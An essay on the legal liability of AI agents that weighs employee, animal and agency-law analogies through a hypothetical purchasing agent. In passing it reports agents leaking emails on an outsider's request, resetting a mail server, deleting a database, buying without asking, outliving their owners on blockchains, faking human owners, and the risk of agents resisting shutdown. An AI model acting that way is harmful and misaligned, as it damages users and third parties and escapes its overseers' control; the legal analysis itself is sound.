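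Lior also argues that the rival analogies reduce to this one. Whether people compare AI to a product, an animal or an electronic person, they end up looking for a human owner, keeper or guardian to pay on its behalf. That is largely true, but it doesn't settle which human should pay. Product law holds the maker liable, while employment law holds the business that uses the worker liable. Lior places liability on those in control of the system, but the developer and the deployer usually share control over an AI agent. When one employer lends a worker to another, courts face a similar problem and usually ask who controlled the work at the relevant time. With an AI agent, both companies may have controlled it.

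In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues see this division of control as one reason the doctrine fits AI badly. They still endorse the doctrine's underlying intuition that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

Another argument for treating AI agents like employees is fairness between businesses. If a company has to pay for a human clerk's mistakes but not for an AI agent's, it can reduce its liability by replacing the clerk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that equal treatment might discourage companies from automating jobs to avoid liability. Ayres and Balkin similarly think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care. The law has not generally applied that principle to other machines. A warehouse that replaces a forklift driver with a conveyor belt stops being vicariously liable for the driver, and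 its liability for the belt depends on ordinary negligence and safety law. To justify treating AI agents differently from other machines, supporters of the employee framing have to argue that an agent takes over the clerk's judgment as well as labour.

### The deleted records and the $40,000 order

Suppose a court treats the purchasing agent as the firm's employee and accepts that deleting the third company's records was a wrong. The third company then has to show that the deletion fell within the scope of the job. The firm will reply that it wanted stock and never asked the agent to delete any records. This reply is weak for the same reason that the bus company lost in *Limpus*. The agent was using the inventory system to restock, through an account it had for that purpose, and it did the job badly. The firm would have to pay the $100,000.

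The facts that mattered under the tool framing now matter less to the third company, which can recover from the firm even if the agent had a clean record and the firm chose cautious settings. Earlier errors and ignored warnings would support a second claim, for negligent supervision, but the third company may not need it. The access settings still affect who ultimately bears the loss, because the firm could seek a contribution from the developer or the operator of the shared system.

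Imputation would also affect how much the firm pays if several parties were at fault. Suppose a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the agent's own mistake, 35% to the firm for poor supervision and 35% to the operator for letting every account delete everything. If the agent's share were imputed to the firm, the firm would bear 65% and, under Pennsylvania's threshold, could have to pay the full $100,000. If the jury instead had to leave the agent out and rescale the other shares, the firm and the operator would each bear 50%, and the firm would pay $50,000.

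Vicarious liability works well for victims partly because employers usually have more money than their employees. With AI agents, the deployer may be a five-person firm that can't pay the damages, while the developer may be one of the richest companies in the world. Compulsory insurance for deployers would help, as would treating the developer as a joint employer, but the ordinary employment rule provides neither.

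The employee framing helps little with the $40,000 order. The supplier's claim for payment depends on whether the AI agent had authority to bind the firm, which is a question of agency law. The firm could in theory sue a human buyer for ignoring a $5,000 limit, although employers rarely do. It cannot sue the AI agent, so any claim would have to rest on its contract with the developer, as under the tool framing.

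### Whether software can do wrong

An employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee being liable. If a clerk carelessly deletes another company's records, the clerk has breached a duty to that company, and the employer is liable for that breach. Software owes no duties, so on a strict view an AI agent that malfunctions is not negligent, and its deployer is not vicariously liable.

Ayres and Balkin accept that current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense but do not think this matters much. Courts already judge people by external standards. A driver who does her best is still negligent if she drives worse than a reasonable person would, and courts read a contract as a reasonable person would understand it. The law sometimes requires proof of what a defendant actually knew or meant, chiefly to protect human freedom. For example, people might stop criticising public figures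 if any honest error could lead to a defamation judgment. A program has no such freedom to protect and does not become afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin would therefore presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want courts to treat some AI conduct as intentional. Courts would use a list of factors to decide when to do so, and would attribute the conduct to people without giving the AI legal status.

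An objective standard doesn't require the agent to have a mind, but a court must still decide whose conduct to measure. It could compare the agent's act with what a careful clerk would have done. The bad deletion would then be enough to make the deployer liable, however careful it had been. Alternatively, the court could measure the conduct of the people who designed and deployed the agent. The claimant would then have to prove human carelessness, as in ordinary negligence, and would get no compensation if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Passages in Ayres and Balkin support each approach. Their objection to a lower duty of care for AI supports the clerk comparison. When they discuss false statements about people, however, they reject the comparison between a language model and a careless journalist, because a model does not investigate sources as a journalist should. They prefer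 the analogy of a defectively designed product.

That comparison is easiest to make when the mistake is gross. Cheong and colleagues object that no professional baseline exists for AI agents, and that the same agent can complete a task on one run and fail on the next. But in one incident they cite, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A court needs no professional standard for AI agents to conclude that a human administrator who did this would have been careless. Subtler errors are harder to judge. An agent that reads 10,000 supplier pages overnight and misreads one may have done much better than any human team. Courts normally judge a human employee's particular mistake and give little credit for thousands of correct decisions, but it is unclear whether they would be equally strict about software.

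Cheong and colleagues also argue that the scope-of-employment test does not carry over to AI agents, because it depends on human failings such as drunkenness, fatigue and private motives. This objection seems weaker. An agent has no personal errands to run, so nearly everything it does will be part of some task the deployer gave it. Where motive is a poor guide, a court could follow *Bushey* and ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of using such an agent.

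Prompt injection is harder to fit into the employee metaphor because the agent is following an outsider's instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request. An employee tricked by a fraudster is still doing the employer's work, while one who takes a bribe may not be. The agents' behaviour looks more like that of the tricked employee, so the deployer should probably remain liable.

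### An employee nobody can dismiss

Liability and the threat of dismissal give human employees reasons to be careful when nobody is watching. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no assets, income, reputation or freedom to lose. Lior would agree, and treats this as a reason to make the principal pay. Vicarious liability works mainly by giving the employer a reason to prevent accidents. It has never depended heavily on punishing the employee, who often cannot afford to compensate anyone.

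The objection is stronger for oversight. An employer can replace a careless clerk with someone who has different habits, but a deployer who replaces a careless agent with another copy of the same model will get much the same habits, and other customers' copies will have them too. However, the developer can fix the fault in every copy.

Employers also trust employees in ways that do not suit software. The union in *Spencer* did not closely monitor its cars because its manager thought an employee who could not be trusted with a car could not be trusted to represent the union's members. That policy was risky even with people. A deployer can infer less from good work on one task when the worker is an agent, because an agent may handle a difficult purchase well and then fail at something no competent clerk would get wrong. The deployer therefore has to rely more on restricting what the agent can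 do.

### Managing an agent like a member of staff

Some companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts, and researchers have begun to test whether labelling agents as employees affects how people assign blame and check work. Several ordinary management practices can be adapted for agents. For example, a job description would list the agent's tasks, the systems it may use and the decisions it must refer to a person. The purchasing agent's would include the $5,000 limit and a ban on changing other companies' records. The software should enforce both, because an agent can misread a job description as easily as it can misread a supplier's page.

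A named human manager would review the agent's work and have the power to stop it. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that non-human legal persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable person in that position. Naming a manager solves this problem only if the manager has the time and technical access to intervene, because otherwise the company has mostly just chosen in advance whom to blame.

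Staged access resembles a probation period. The agent might begin by drafting orders for approval, then place small orders alone, and receive a larger budget after several months without serious errors. The comparison fails when the developer updates the underlying model, because the old version produced the record that justified the larger budget. A sensible deployer would repeat at least part of the probation after a major update.

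The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, which states can adopt or adapt, is a formal rule of this kind. It governs how lawyers supervise non-lawyers who assist them, such as paralegals and outside contractors. A law firm's managers and the lawyers who directly supervise these assistants must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep the assistants' conduct compatible with lawyers' professional duties. The Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, requires managers to set clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to see that staff receive training and follow their professional obligations when using it. People often summarise the position on AI as a duty to supervise the software like a non-lawyer assistant, which goes a little further than the opinion does. How much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task.

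Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise their assistants, as an employer would, but does not impose vicarious liability. A lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or had authority over the assistant and knew of the misconduct in time to avoid or reduce the damage but failed to act. A lawyer who supervised an AI agent properly and knew nothing of its mistake would not have broken the rule, although the client might still sue the firm.

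## The AI agent as an animal

An employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee having done wrong, a requirement that is hard to apply when the employee is software. Animal law avoids this problem because a keeper may have to pay when a dog bites someone, even though the dog owes nobody a duty of care and cannot be negligent. Cofone (2018) places robots and AI agents on a continuum between tools and people, and animals are probably the most familiar things in between.

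Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at MIT, argues for the animal comparison in *The New Breed* (2021), a book mainly about robots. She contends that likening robots to people makes it too easy to blame the machine, whereas people have long taken responsibility for animals that act on their own. This is a good reason to look for a responsible human, but a legislature would still have to choose which rule to borrow, because the law treats tigers, dogs and straying cattle differently.

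### Tigers, dogs and straying cattle

English common law traditionally divided animals into wild and domestic. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, was strictly liable for the harm it did, because courts presumed that the keeper knew of the danger. The keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only after learning that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency, such as biting.

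The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales with a similar scheme built on three ideas:

- A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, so an animal can have several keepers.
- A dangerous species is one that people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate, and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or to cause damage that is severe if it happens at all. The keeper is liable for any damage, whether or not the keeper knew of the danger. Dogs never qualify, however fierce they are.
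- A known tendency makes the keeper of any other animal liable. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe. The likelihood must come from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances, as when a dog is guarding puppies. The keeper must also have known of those characteristics. If an employee was in charge of the animal, what the employee knew counts too.

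Anyone who borrows the last of these rules should redraft it. Deka Chambers (2021), a group of barristers, reports that one appeal judge called the rule "oracular and opaque" and another "grotesque".

A separate rule for straying livestock applies regardless of what the possessor knew. If cows wander into a neighbour's field and ruin the crop, whoever possesses the cows must pay for the damage. The neighbour does not lose the claim merely because a fence would have kept the cows out.

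### What a dog's owner ought to know

Many American states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) counts about 36 states with statutes that make owners liable for at least some injuries even if the dog had never seemed dangerous. California's statute covers only bites, and Tennessee's covers dogs running loose. Maryland presumes that the owner knew of the danger but lets the owner prove otherwise. Victims who provoked the dog or were trespassing often cannot claim.

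New York still requires knowledge for strict liability, but it is enough that the owner should have known the animal was dangerous. In the New York Court of Appeals case *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), a dog slipped past one of its owners at the front door and bit a postal worker delivering a package. The owner testified that he had never seen it growl or bare its teeth, and there was no evidence that it had bitten anyone before. But two other postal workers swore that it regularly snarled and slammed into the windows when they came to the house, so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed. The court held that a jury could find that the owners should have known of the danger.

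The court also allowed Flanders to sue for negligence, overruling a 2006 decision that had barred such claims against owners of domestic animals. It reasoned in part that a rule based on knowledge alone gives owners little incentive to find out how their animals behave. A deployer that could avoid liability by not knowing about its AI agent's earlier mistakes would likewise have a good reason not to read the agent's logs.

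### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed a framework that compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives, and has expanded it with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Weinstock describes it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. The framework rates agents on domesticity, meaning their link to a responsible party and how far people can control them, and on dangerousness, meaning how much harm they could do. Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous.

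| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour | Pit bull: an AI system used by the military |
| Not domesticated | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

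The framework usefully separates who is responsible for an agent from how much harm it can do. However, its categories do not match those of animal law. A captive wolf's keeper is strictly liable, so this is one of the easiest cases for a victim. Weinstock's wolf has no owner, so the victim has nobody to sue. The military system has a clear owner and can do severe harm, so its closest legal equivalent is a tiger in a zoo.

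Domesticity also combines ownership and control, though an agent can have one without the other. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had an obvious owner, but nobody controlled it during the nine critical seconds. A victim needs an owner with money to get compensation, but preventing the harm requires control.

Weinstock expects true wolves to emerge from long chains of agents instructing other agents, where nobody can trace an action back to a person. Agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them would be strays. In both cases, the law could in principle hold the person who started the process responsible, but the victim would still have to find that person and prove the connection.

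Weinstock also cites the Charter of the Forest as a model, describing it as a comprehensive 12th-century system for dealing with dogs, wolves and foxes of different sizes and degrees of danger. The Charter is a poor example. According to St John's College, Oxford's *The Charter of the Forest of King Henry III*, the king issued it on 6 November 1217, in the 13th century. Only one clause deals with dogs, and none mentions wolves or foxes. That clause requires an inspection every third year to check that dogs in the forest have had three claws cut from a forefoot, and sets a three-shilling fine for owners who have not complied.

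A genuine text from 1184, *The Assize of the Forest*, bans dogs from the king's forests without a warrant and orders the maiming of mastiffs. Dog Law Reporter's *Hierarchy and Insurrection in the Medieval Forest* (2011) quotes a fuller classification from John Manwood's late 16th-century treatise, in which greyhounds and spaniels needed a royal grant but little dogs and maimed mastiffs did not. These rules were meant to protect the king's deer, not to compensate people bitten by dogs. They are a better precedent for access controls than for liability, because they limited which dogs could enter a protected area and what those dogs could do there.

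### Adapting the Animals Act

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act. Krook is mainly concerned with crimes that no human intended, such as an agent responding to a request to make money by setting up a pyramid scheme and hiring people online to help run it. Krook compares releasing an agent to letting a wild animal loose. The user, as keeper, would be liable for harm after losing control of an agent they knew to be a "dangerous species", which might include an agent with known criminal tendencies or one without safeguards. Krook concedes that the rule might not cover an agent's first offence, because the user would not have known that the agent was dangerous.

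That concession rests on a misreading of the Animals Act. Krook treats knowledge as a condition of liability for dangerous species and gives the example of a dog known to have attacked people. Under the Act, dogs are not a dangerous species, and the keeper of an animal that does belong to one is liable whether or not they knew it was dangerous. This rule would suit Krook's purpose better because it would cover a first incident. A legislature should confine it, like other forms of strict liability, to a few particular dangers. The rule is easier to justify for compensation, which is all the Act provides, than for the criminal liability Krook has in mind.

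Deciding which agents are dangerous would be harder than listing dangerous species. A tiger is dangerous whoever owns it, but much of an AI agent's danger comes from its permissions, which a user can change quickly. A purchasing agent that can only draft orders is fairly harmless until it gets access to the company's bank account. A statute should therefore define dangerous agents partly by their permissions, such as permission to move large sums or delete other people's data without approval. Weinstock's dangerousness scale already takes account of access to money.

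### The deleted records with and without an earlier error

Animal law does not help with the $40,000 order, because animals do not make contracts. It could make the firm, as the agent's keeper, liable for the third company's $100,000 loss.

Suppose that the purchasing agent had worked for six months without touching another company's records. Alternatively, suppose that it had deleted another company's stock figures a month earlier, and that the employee in charge of it had restored them without telling anyone. The result depends on which rule a legislature borrows:

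| Rule for the agent | No earlier error | Earlier deletion known to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous species | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| Domestic animal with a known tendency | Firm pays only if negligent | Firm pays |
| Dog-bite statute with no knowledge requirement | Firm pays | Firm pays |

Under the known-tendency rule, the employee's silence would not protect the firm, because the employee's knowledge counts as the firm's. If the firm had tightened the agent's settings after the first deletion and the agent had found a way round them, the firm would have a decent defence to a negligence claim but would still be strictly liable.

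The earlier error must also be of the same kind as the one that caused the harm. If the firm knew only that the agent tended to overspend, it did not know that the agent might delete records. The case would be harder if the earlier error appeared only in a log that nobody had read. The English Act requires that the keeper, or the employee in charge, actually knew of the tendency, but in New York the third company could argue that the firm should have known.

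The English wording is also a poor fit for AI agents because it covers characteristics that a species does not normally have, and copies of an agent are almost identical. If every copy tends to delete records, that tendency is normal for the "species", and the firm could escape liability unless the tendency appeared only in particular circumstances. A statute for AI agents should leave this condition out.

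The rule for straying livestock may be a better model. The agent was doing an ordinary job when it entered someone else's records and damaged them, much as a cow strays into a field and damages the crops. The firm would have to pay even if the agent had never caused damage before, and the third company would not lose its claim merely for leaving its files unlocked. The firm's best reply would be that a shared inventory system is more like common pasture than a neighbour's field. A legislature would have to decide whether each company's records count as its own land.

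### Agents that outlive their owners

Finding a keeper is hardest when an agent's owner has died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, considers agents that run on blockchains, which are networks built so that no single operator can shut them down. Such an agent could hold cryptocurrency, earn money by trading and pay for its own computing, so it would keep running after its owner died or lost the keys. Hu and Fangting call these agents feral because people developed their abilities for human purposes but no longer supervise them. The idea has some basis in existing technology. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and create successors.

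The paper imagines a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. If the owner died and the heir did not claim the agent, a community of verified humans would vote on a new owner. Hu and Fangting also describe ways to defeat their own proposal. A thief could fake the owner's death to take over the agent, and a valuable agent could give someone a motive for murder. An agent could also invent a human owner by paying people to pass identity checks on its behalf. This last attack is a problem for any register of agents, since the entries are only as reliable as the identity checks behind them.

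The Animals Act deals with abandonment more simply. When nobody owns or possesses an animal, its last keeper remains responsible until someone else becomes its keeper. A similar rule would stop a deployer from escaping liability by abandoning an agent or losing the password. It would be less useful after the owner's death, because even if the claim passed to the estate, the estate might have no money. Weinstock raises the possibility of legal personality for agents that nobody controls. If an agent runs on a rented account, an easier solution is for the provider to close the account when the payments stop.

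### Collars, gates and pounds

Legislators could also borrow ways to prevent harm from animal law without accepting the rest of the comparison. For example, they could require agents to be registered and to carry an identifying tag. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar naming its owner. Participants in a March 2026 Berkman Klein Center workshop, *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age*, discussed "license plates" for agents and how anonymous these should be. A license plate seems a sensible compromise, because anyone can report the number but only the authorities can look up the owner's name.

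Restricted entry could prevent more harm than a tag. Weinstock gives the example of a shopping site that lets agents browse but not buy. The shared inventory system could let a restocking agent read other companies' records but not change them, which would have prevented the third company's loss. The difficulty is deciding who sets the rules. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer uses a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity to ask whether platforms' own rules or open protocols will govern agents. A platform that controls entry could exclude a competitor's agent and call the exclusion a safety measure.

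The rules on stray livestock offer a model for stopping an agent whose owner is missing. Under the Animals Act, the occupier of land can detain livestock that has strayed there with nobody in control of it. The occupier must notify the police, and the owner if known, within 48 hours, and can sell the animals after 14 days. Someone who takes in an animal to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper merely by doing so. An equivalent rule would let a platform suspend a stray agent without becoming liable for what it had done, if the platform notified the owner and preserved the agent's data. Hu and Fangting point out that nobody may be able to stop an agent on a blockchain, in which case exchanges and other services would have to contain it by refusing to deal with it.

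Some American dangerous-dog laws require the owner to keep the dog on a leash and buy liability insurance. A regulator could similarly restrict an AI agent's permissions after a serious incident and require its deployer to carry insurance.

### Breeders, copies and new versions

Animals have no manufacturer, so comparing AI agents to them can draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. A developer can often change every copy of an agent, while a breeder may influence a dog's temperament but cannot alter dogs already sold. Krook's version of the Animals Act makes only the user a keeper, but Krook separately proposes strict criminal liability for developers whose agents create society-wide risks.

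Legislators could fix this by following the Act's definition of a keeper more closely. That definition covers anyone who owns or possesses the animal. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and can switch it off fits it at least as well as the customer who rents the agent. Both could be keepers, and product liability could also apply.

The known-tendency rule is also harder to apply to AI agents because they are copied. An owner whose dog bites someone learns about that dog, but when an AI agent deletes someone's records, the incident may reveal a fault in thousands of copies, and the other deployers may never hear about it. The rule would work properly only if developers had to warn every deployer about serious incidents. Krook sees a related difficulty with punishment, because a user can replace a banned copy by opening a new session, while a ban on the whole model would affect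 copies that had caused no harm.

After an update, a known tendency is a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave, and so is a good probation record. The firm could then argue that the agent it knew to be dangerous no longer existed. Legislators could respond by requiring courts to presume that a known tendency survives an update until tests show that it has gone. A five-person firm would probably need the developer's test results to rebut that presumption, so the developer should have to provide them.

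## The AI agent as a legal agent

Animal law does not settle whether the firm must pay for the $40,000 of goods that its AI purchasing agent ordered by mistake. Agency law could settle this if the agent were human, because it determines when one person can commit another to a contract. Courts have long applied it to brokers, sales representatives and company officers. American law does not currently recognise software as a legal agent, but lawyers still turn to agency law because it has the most developed rules on delegation.

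### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use "agent" for a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses the actions most likely to achieve an objective. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, compare this with the legal meaning. One person builds a software agent and often another switches it on, whereas a legal agent must agree to act for a principal. The software is a tool that increases what its user can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, so a contract the agent signs becomes the principal's contract.

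Computer science and law also treat mistakes differently. Desai and Riedl discuss a chess program that can act beyond the board and, to win, distracts its opponent or grabs extra computing power. A computer scientist would say that the programmer specified the objective badly. A lawyer would also ask whether anyone had authorised those methods and how they affected other people. The standard computing theory of agents leaves out third parties, whom much of agency law exists to protect.

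### How legal agency works

The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It summarises judge-made law and is not itself binding, though courts and state legislatures often follow it. An agency relationship arises when a principal shows that another person is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. The parties' own label does not determine whether the relationship exists, so a contract can call someone an agent who is not one, and two people can become principal and agent without using the words.

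Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do so, because the boss stressed urgency and set no budget, but probably would not have authority to charter a plane.

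Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that an agent has authority. Suppose a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids orders above $5,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably enforce an $8,000 order if purchasing managers commonly place orders of that size. The agent cannot create apparent authority simply by claiming to have authority. Without a rule like this, as Desai and Riedl explain, principals could keep their agents' profitable deals and disown the bad ones, and nobody could rely on an agent.

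A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Conduct can count as approval, such as selling the goods after learning that the agent ordered them without authority. Ratification covers the whole deal, so the principal cannot keep the well-priced goods in a shipment and reject the rest.

Outsiders also need to know whom they are dealing with. If an agent names the principal and has authority, the contract is normally between the principal and the outsider alone. If the agent conceals who the principal is, or that there is one, the agent becomes a party too and may have to perform the contract. This gives human agents a good reason to disclose their principals. The rule does not have the same effect on software, which cannot be a party to a contract and has no money.

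In return for the power to bind someone else, a legal agent owes duties to the principal:

- Loyalty. The agent must put the principal's interests first. That rules out secret commissions, helping the other side of a deal, competing with the principal and using the principal's confidential information for other purposes.
- Obedience. The agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within its actual authority.
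- Care. The agent must show the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and more if it has special skills.
- Disclosure. The agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that matter to the job or that the principal would want to know.

Because agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, someone who hires a broker does not have to list every way the broker might cheat. A similar duty is appealing for AI agents because complete instructions for them are hard to write.

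### Why software does not qualify

A comment in the Restatement on who can be a principal or an agent states that a computer program can be neither, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This fits the Restatement's list of eligible persons, which covers individuals, governments, organisations and other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A program cannot agree to act for anyone or owe damages for doing the job badly.

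The Restatement's comment on instrumentalities begins with "at present", which leaves room for change. Kolt (2026) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. Scholars still disagree. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, so unpredictable software raises little that is new. Anthony Bellia thinks that giving bots actual authority would make the relationship unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law would complicate the response to unexpected software behaviour for no benefit.

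Kolt mentions the possible compromise of applying more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous. This would be awkward because, unless some other rule applies, a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would therefore help outsiders least when software behaved most unexpectedly, as Simon Chesterman has pointed out. If courts treated a highly autonomous AI agent as a legal agent, its user might escape liability by arguing that it exceeded its authority, a defense unavailable to the user of an ordinary tool such as a hammer.

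Legislators can use the word "agent" without adopting agency law. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) uses the term "electronic agent" but treats the program as a tool, attributing its acts to the person who uses it. A court applying this rule does not need to decide whether the program agreed to anything or what it reasonably believed.

### Looking for the agent among the companies

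If the software cannot be a legal agent, the company behind it still could be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper by Cheong and co-authors, lists four misconceptions about AI agents and agency law, and the replies to them mostly concern the companies:

- Users may think that an AI agent is their legal agent. Software has no legal personality, so the legal agent, if there is one, is the company that deploys it.
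- They may think it more loyal than a person, because it has no self-interest. In fact the model's trainer, its host, the developer of the application and the user all shape what it does, and their wishes can conflict.
- They may expect agency law to make it loyal. Liability deters people, but software does not fear a lawsuit.
- They may assume that it owes them the duties of a human agent. Those duties vary between states, parties can modify them by contract, and providers often use their terms of service to cap liability or require arbitration.

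The paper's examples show how much the legal relationship depends on who put the agent to work. When someone asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flight, there is no agency, because the software does not deal with anyone on the user's behalf. When a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a seat for under $300, the traveller is the third party, because the agent belongs to the airline. When a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch novels to publishers, LitAI is the author's legal agent, and the software is part of how it does the work.

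The paper also concludes that the coding tool Cursor is not a legal agent when it updates a user's blog, because it acts in the user's name rather than its own. That reason is weak, since human agents routinely act in their principals' names. The better reason is that the Cursor program is not a person.

The software is also hard to treat as a subagent that LitAI appoints to help it. A subagent has to answer to the author for its mistakes and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. Software can't answer for its mistakes, and it doesn't reliably put the author's interests first because a developer's instructions generally override a user's. *Agents Aren't Agents* therefore holds that the only plausible arrangement is to make the provider fully responsible.

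In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the vendor, Workday, not its software. This avoids the Restatement's objection to treating software as an agent, because a company can agree to act, owe duties and pay damages. But under the common-law test, a vendor is an agent only if it agreed to act on the customer's behalf and under the customer's control. A company that sells the same service to thousands of customers on its own standard terms can argue that it controls the service and is only supplying a product.

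The difference could be worth $40,000 to the firm with the purchasing agent. If the vendor were the firm's legal agent, it would owe the firm care and obedience, and a purchase at eight times the limit looks like a breach of both. A software supplier would probably owe the firm little, because it would owe only what the contract provided.

### Information, discretion and loyalty

Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong when people hand tasks to software, but does not argue that AI agents are legal agents. The article's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000.

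The user will have much less information than the agent about what the agent is doing. Before handing over the money, the user cannot easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant is any good at retail. Afterwards, the profit is easy to measure, but the user may not learn how the agent made it. A human agent would have to disclose important facts. Imposing the same duty on software is hard because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether its output accurately reflects that knowledge.

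The instruction also leaves most decisions open, such as which products to sell, which customers to approach and how to advertise. Human agents face the same problem, and the law requires them to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which should make them ask more often. But every question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

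Loyalty is a problem even if the software has no interests of its own, because its developer is usually a company that does. An AI agent could use a customer's confidential information to personalise advertising or train a new model. Desai and Riedl give a simpler example. A user asks for a record player costing less than $450, and the agent buys one for $350 although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent has followed its instructions, but if its provider receives a commission from the more expensive shop, a human agent in the same position would have broken the duty of loyalty. One AI shopping service, Daydream, reportedly takes a 20% commission on sales.

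OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. It gives as an example of acceptable behavior a shop's assistant that declines to sell a competitor's product and steers the customer back to the shop's own. This is reasonable for an assistant that works for the shop, but it would be disloyal in an agent the customer had engaged to find the best deal.

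An AI agent that always obeyed its user would also be dangerous. *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the term "AI henchmen" for agents that carry out any command, however harmful or illegal, and treats safety rules as one source of divided loyalty. Treating safety rules this way seems to overstate the conflict, because human agents never had to obey unlawful instructions. An AI agent that refuses to commit fraud is behaving as a loyal human agent should. Hidden commissions are harder to reconcile with agency law, and a rule could ban them or require their disclosure without changing the safety rules.

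### Why the usual remedies may fail

Principals normally control agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of sanctions. Kolt argues that all three may work badly on AI agents.

Performance pay works because people want money. Developers could in principle build software that cared about its own wealth, but Matthew Oliver has observed that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm by shirking or cheating, but an AI agent may be unable to do the task, and a bonus would not have helped the purchasing agent read the supplier's page.

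Monitoring is difficult because AI agents act quickly, in large numbers and sometimes in ways that people find hard to interpret. Having a person check everything would remove most of the benefit of delegation. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail too, and people may trust the combined system too much. But software can record its own activity in more detail than employees would tolerate. Kolt accepts this and recommends logs, identifiers for agents and better access for outside auditors.

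Sanctions pose the same problem here as when AI agents are treated as employees, because an AI agent has nothing to lose. Even switching one off may be expensive if a business depends on it. If developers made AI agents value their own freedom so that courts could threaten it, the agents would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

These arguments are convincing about the software but much less so about the companies that develop and deploy it, which care about money and reputation and can change how an agent behaves. Kolt reaches a similar conclusion, proposing to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Agency law is useful here mainly for describing the failure, and less so for choosing the defendant.

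### Controls in the software

Desai and Riedl think legal scholars have underestimated the existing controls on online commerce. An AI agent usually buys things through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed formats through which one program can make requests of another. The shop's system checks the request, the bank's system checks the payment, and either can reject the purchase.

Suppose a historian tells an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, as once happened to a book about flies on Amazon. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, and the agent reports that it has failed. A more careful user could also ask the bank for an alert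 on every purchase above $250 and dispute a charge afterwards.

This works well for the $24 million book but poorly for the $40,000 order. A credit limit reflects what the bank thinks a customer can repay, not what the customer wanted to buy. A small firm might well have $50,000 of credit, or an account with the supplier that involves no card. Authentication has the same weakness, because it shows that the order came from the firm's account but not whether the firm authorised it. Smaller errors get through even more easily. When a *Washington Post* reporter tried OpenAI's Operator agent, it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking first, and the reporter learned of the purchase from a card notification.

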